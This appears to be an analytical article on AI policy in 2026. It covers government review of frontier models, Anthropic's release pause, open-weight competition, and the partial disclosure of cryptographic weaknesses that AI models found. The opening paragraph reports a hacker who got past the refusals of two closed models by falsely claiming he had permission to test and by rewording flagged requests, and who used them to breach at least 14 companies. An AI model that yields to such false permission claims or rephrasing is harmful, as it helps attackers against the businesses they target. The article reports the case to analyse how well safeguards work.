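Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker carelessly edited his CV on a computer he was using to launch attacks, which gave investigators his full name. He often typed only vague instructions, and the models researched the targets and wrote exploit code. He told them he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its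 rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren thinks the hacker could now do this with the open-weight model Qwen 3.6.

The case is good evidence that hosted access with safeguards does not stop an unskilled criminal who lies about his purpose. It is weaker evidence about open models, since nobody has repeated the attacks with Qwen. It also involved ordinary hacking, whereas officials worried that Mythos could find zero-days and write exploits for them. Uren himself says Kimi 2.5, an open model from January, was worse than the closed models of the time at finding and exploiting flaws. His evidence suggests that controls on the newest models are close to useless against routine crime but may delay the most advanced attacks until an open model catches up, which has recently taken months.

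Competition from China has also increased the downsides of American restrictions. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, the investor David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called it worrying and warned that too much bureaucracy could make the United States lose its lead, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. A business that lost access to Fable overnight also had a reason to prefer a model it could keep on its own servers.

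On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, 2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. The chairs consider the use of these models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

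The recommendations might reduce American dependence on Chinese software, but they would do little to prevent misuse. A purchasing rule for federal contractors would not stop a criminal who has downloaded the same weights. More American open models would also give attackers more to choose from, unless the developers kept dangerous skills out of them more effectively than Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

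### The review after the summer

The administration reportedly finished its review framework in early August but did not publish it. In November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). A White House official had told CNBC in July that the government did not approve or reject releases, and that companies still decided when to release a model and to whom. That is formally true, but Kessler told Congress the same month that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the review.

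OpenAI took a similar approach with its next major release, Astra. In September it said that it would release the model broadly but initially give its strongest hacking abilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This restriction is more precise than the June shutdown because most customers still get the model, just without those abilities.

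Later that month, several AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules, but the audit would not show the public what the government requires before a release.

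The reviews may already go further than the published order. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026) relays an Axios report of 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models far more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. Axios also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

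### Anthropic's own pause

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, those more capable than any so far. The pause will last until its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, improve. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company will use the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. Amodei said that no security problem had prompted the delay.

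Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check any of this, because only Anthropic knew the original training date and only Anthropic will decide when its filters are good enough. The company had released new versions of Fable and Mythos three weeks earlier, so the delay did not affect its current products. Even Tech Trenches believes that something was postponed, because Anthropic's stock market prospectus had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

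The pause on releases is easier to check than the training delay, because customers will notice if a new model appears. But they cannot tell whether Anthropic has a finished model that it would otherwise have sold. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost a large part of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. If so, withholding a model gives an advantage to competitors who keep releasing, which makes even a sincere voluntary pause hard to sustain for long.

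### Publishing a warning without the method

A company can also release only part of a finding. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms, explain their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

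They did say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC said there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use (Smout, in *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*).

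Anthropic had been more open about results that nobody could use in an attack. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened form of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. Their main attack was slower than existing ones at the key sizes people use.

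The withheld weaknesses are harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw because no single company can issue a patch. Browsers, websites, card terminals and cars all have to switch to new cryptographic methods, and some of them will keep accepting the old ones for years. Britain aims to move its most important services by 2031 and finish in 2035. Publishing an attack method now would give attackers a long time to use it.

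### What the announcement gave away

Bostrom points out that just knowing something is possible can help an adversary, and this applies well to mathematics. A researcher who fails to break a code for a year may conclude that it is secure, but has a reason to keep looking if they know somebody else has found a weakness.

Clues about where to look help even more. Suppose a team has ten encryption schemes to study, exactly one has a weakness the team can find, and each scheme takes three months. Finding the weakness would take 16.5 months on average. If clues narrow the list to two, the average falls to 4.5 months.

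There were plenty of clues before the joint statement. Ten days earlier, on 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was virtually certain the AI companies had results that would break some cryptography now in use. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that he cited several reliable sources but did not know the details. He had also mentioned rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break the widely used RSA system. He later stressed that these were only rumours.

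Charles Hoskinson, an entrepreneur, said he had been briefed on one of Anthropic's papers on post-quantum mathematics. To avoid revealing its title, he posted a hash of it, a short code computed from the text. The title can't be calculated from the code, but people can guess titles until one produces the same code. Somebody had found the right title by the next morning, about eleven hours before Anthropic published the papers, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

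The NSA may have revealed more about the secret results on 2 December, when it advised operators of national security systems to list certain algorithms in their systems and mark them as not approved. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda noticed that these algorithms included some widely used elliptic-curve methods, including P-256, but not RSA. According to Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica*, he concluded that those curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack would work on ordinary computers, because the advice didn't mention an advance in quantum computers.

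Valsorda may be wrong. Security expert Ryan Hurst pointed out that the NSA had already excluded P-256 in 2015 and that no attack came to light, though this does not explain why the other curve methods are on the new list. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* also cautions that Valsorda was interpreting indirect wording. Even a wrong inference can waste defenders' time if they hurry to replace the wrong thing.

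Precautions are visible too, and anyone who sees them can guess at the reason. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* says that nobody had told the company what the discoveries were, but its engineers assumed that a well-funded state might now be able to break at least one widely used system. They announced that Firefox would prefer a stronger curve to P-256 whenever a website did not support post-quantum encryption.

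The joint statement also revealed that two companies had made such discoveries separately within a few months. They may not have found the same weakness, but other developers now have reason to expect that a sufficiently good model can find one. This suggests that developers will rediscover such weaknesses faster than Ablon and Bogart estimated for software flaws found by people.

### Would silence have been better?

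Without a warning, few organisations would have paid to replace their cryptography years ahead of schedule. A warning was most needed for digital signatures, which prove that a website or a software update is genuine. Xataka cites a test of 40 well-known websites in which 37 already used post-quantum encryption but none used post-quantum signatures.

Results were also hard to keep secret. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) describes how rumours about Anthropic's papers on post-quantum mathematics caused days of alarm, until a group of cryptographers found no practical break in the standards. Knodel would have preferred everyone to wait for an orderly disclosure. Elliot Glazer instead blamed the people who had kept a harmless result secret for weeks. The cryptographers asked AI companies to share failed attacks as well as successful ones, since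 knowing which systems resisted a strong model would help others choose a replacement.

A partial disclosure leaves outsiders dependent on those who know the rest. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained of having to make security decisions based on "whisper networks". Some people also distrust the NSA because documents leaked in 2013 showed that it had pushed a flawed random number generator into an American standard.

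The NSA may now try to control the research itself. Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see important findings first. But AFP, in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the joint statement as a sign that the two companies were still running tests. Both reports could be right if the companies have stopped looking for new attacks but still measure what each new model can do.

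The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. A delay could still be useful. If foreign models are three to seven months behind in mathematics, roughly the gap for open-weight models on general and hacking tests, then in the first half of 2027 a foreign company could repeat discoveries made in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to have replaced their own cryptography by then, but most other organisations will probably still be using the old algorithms.
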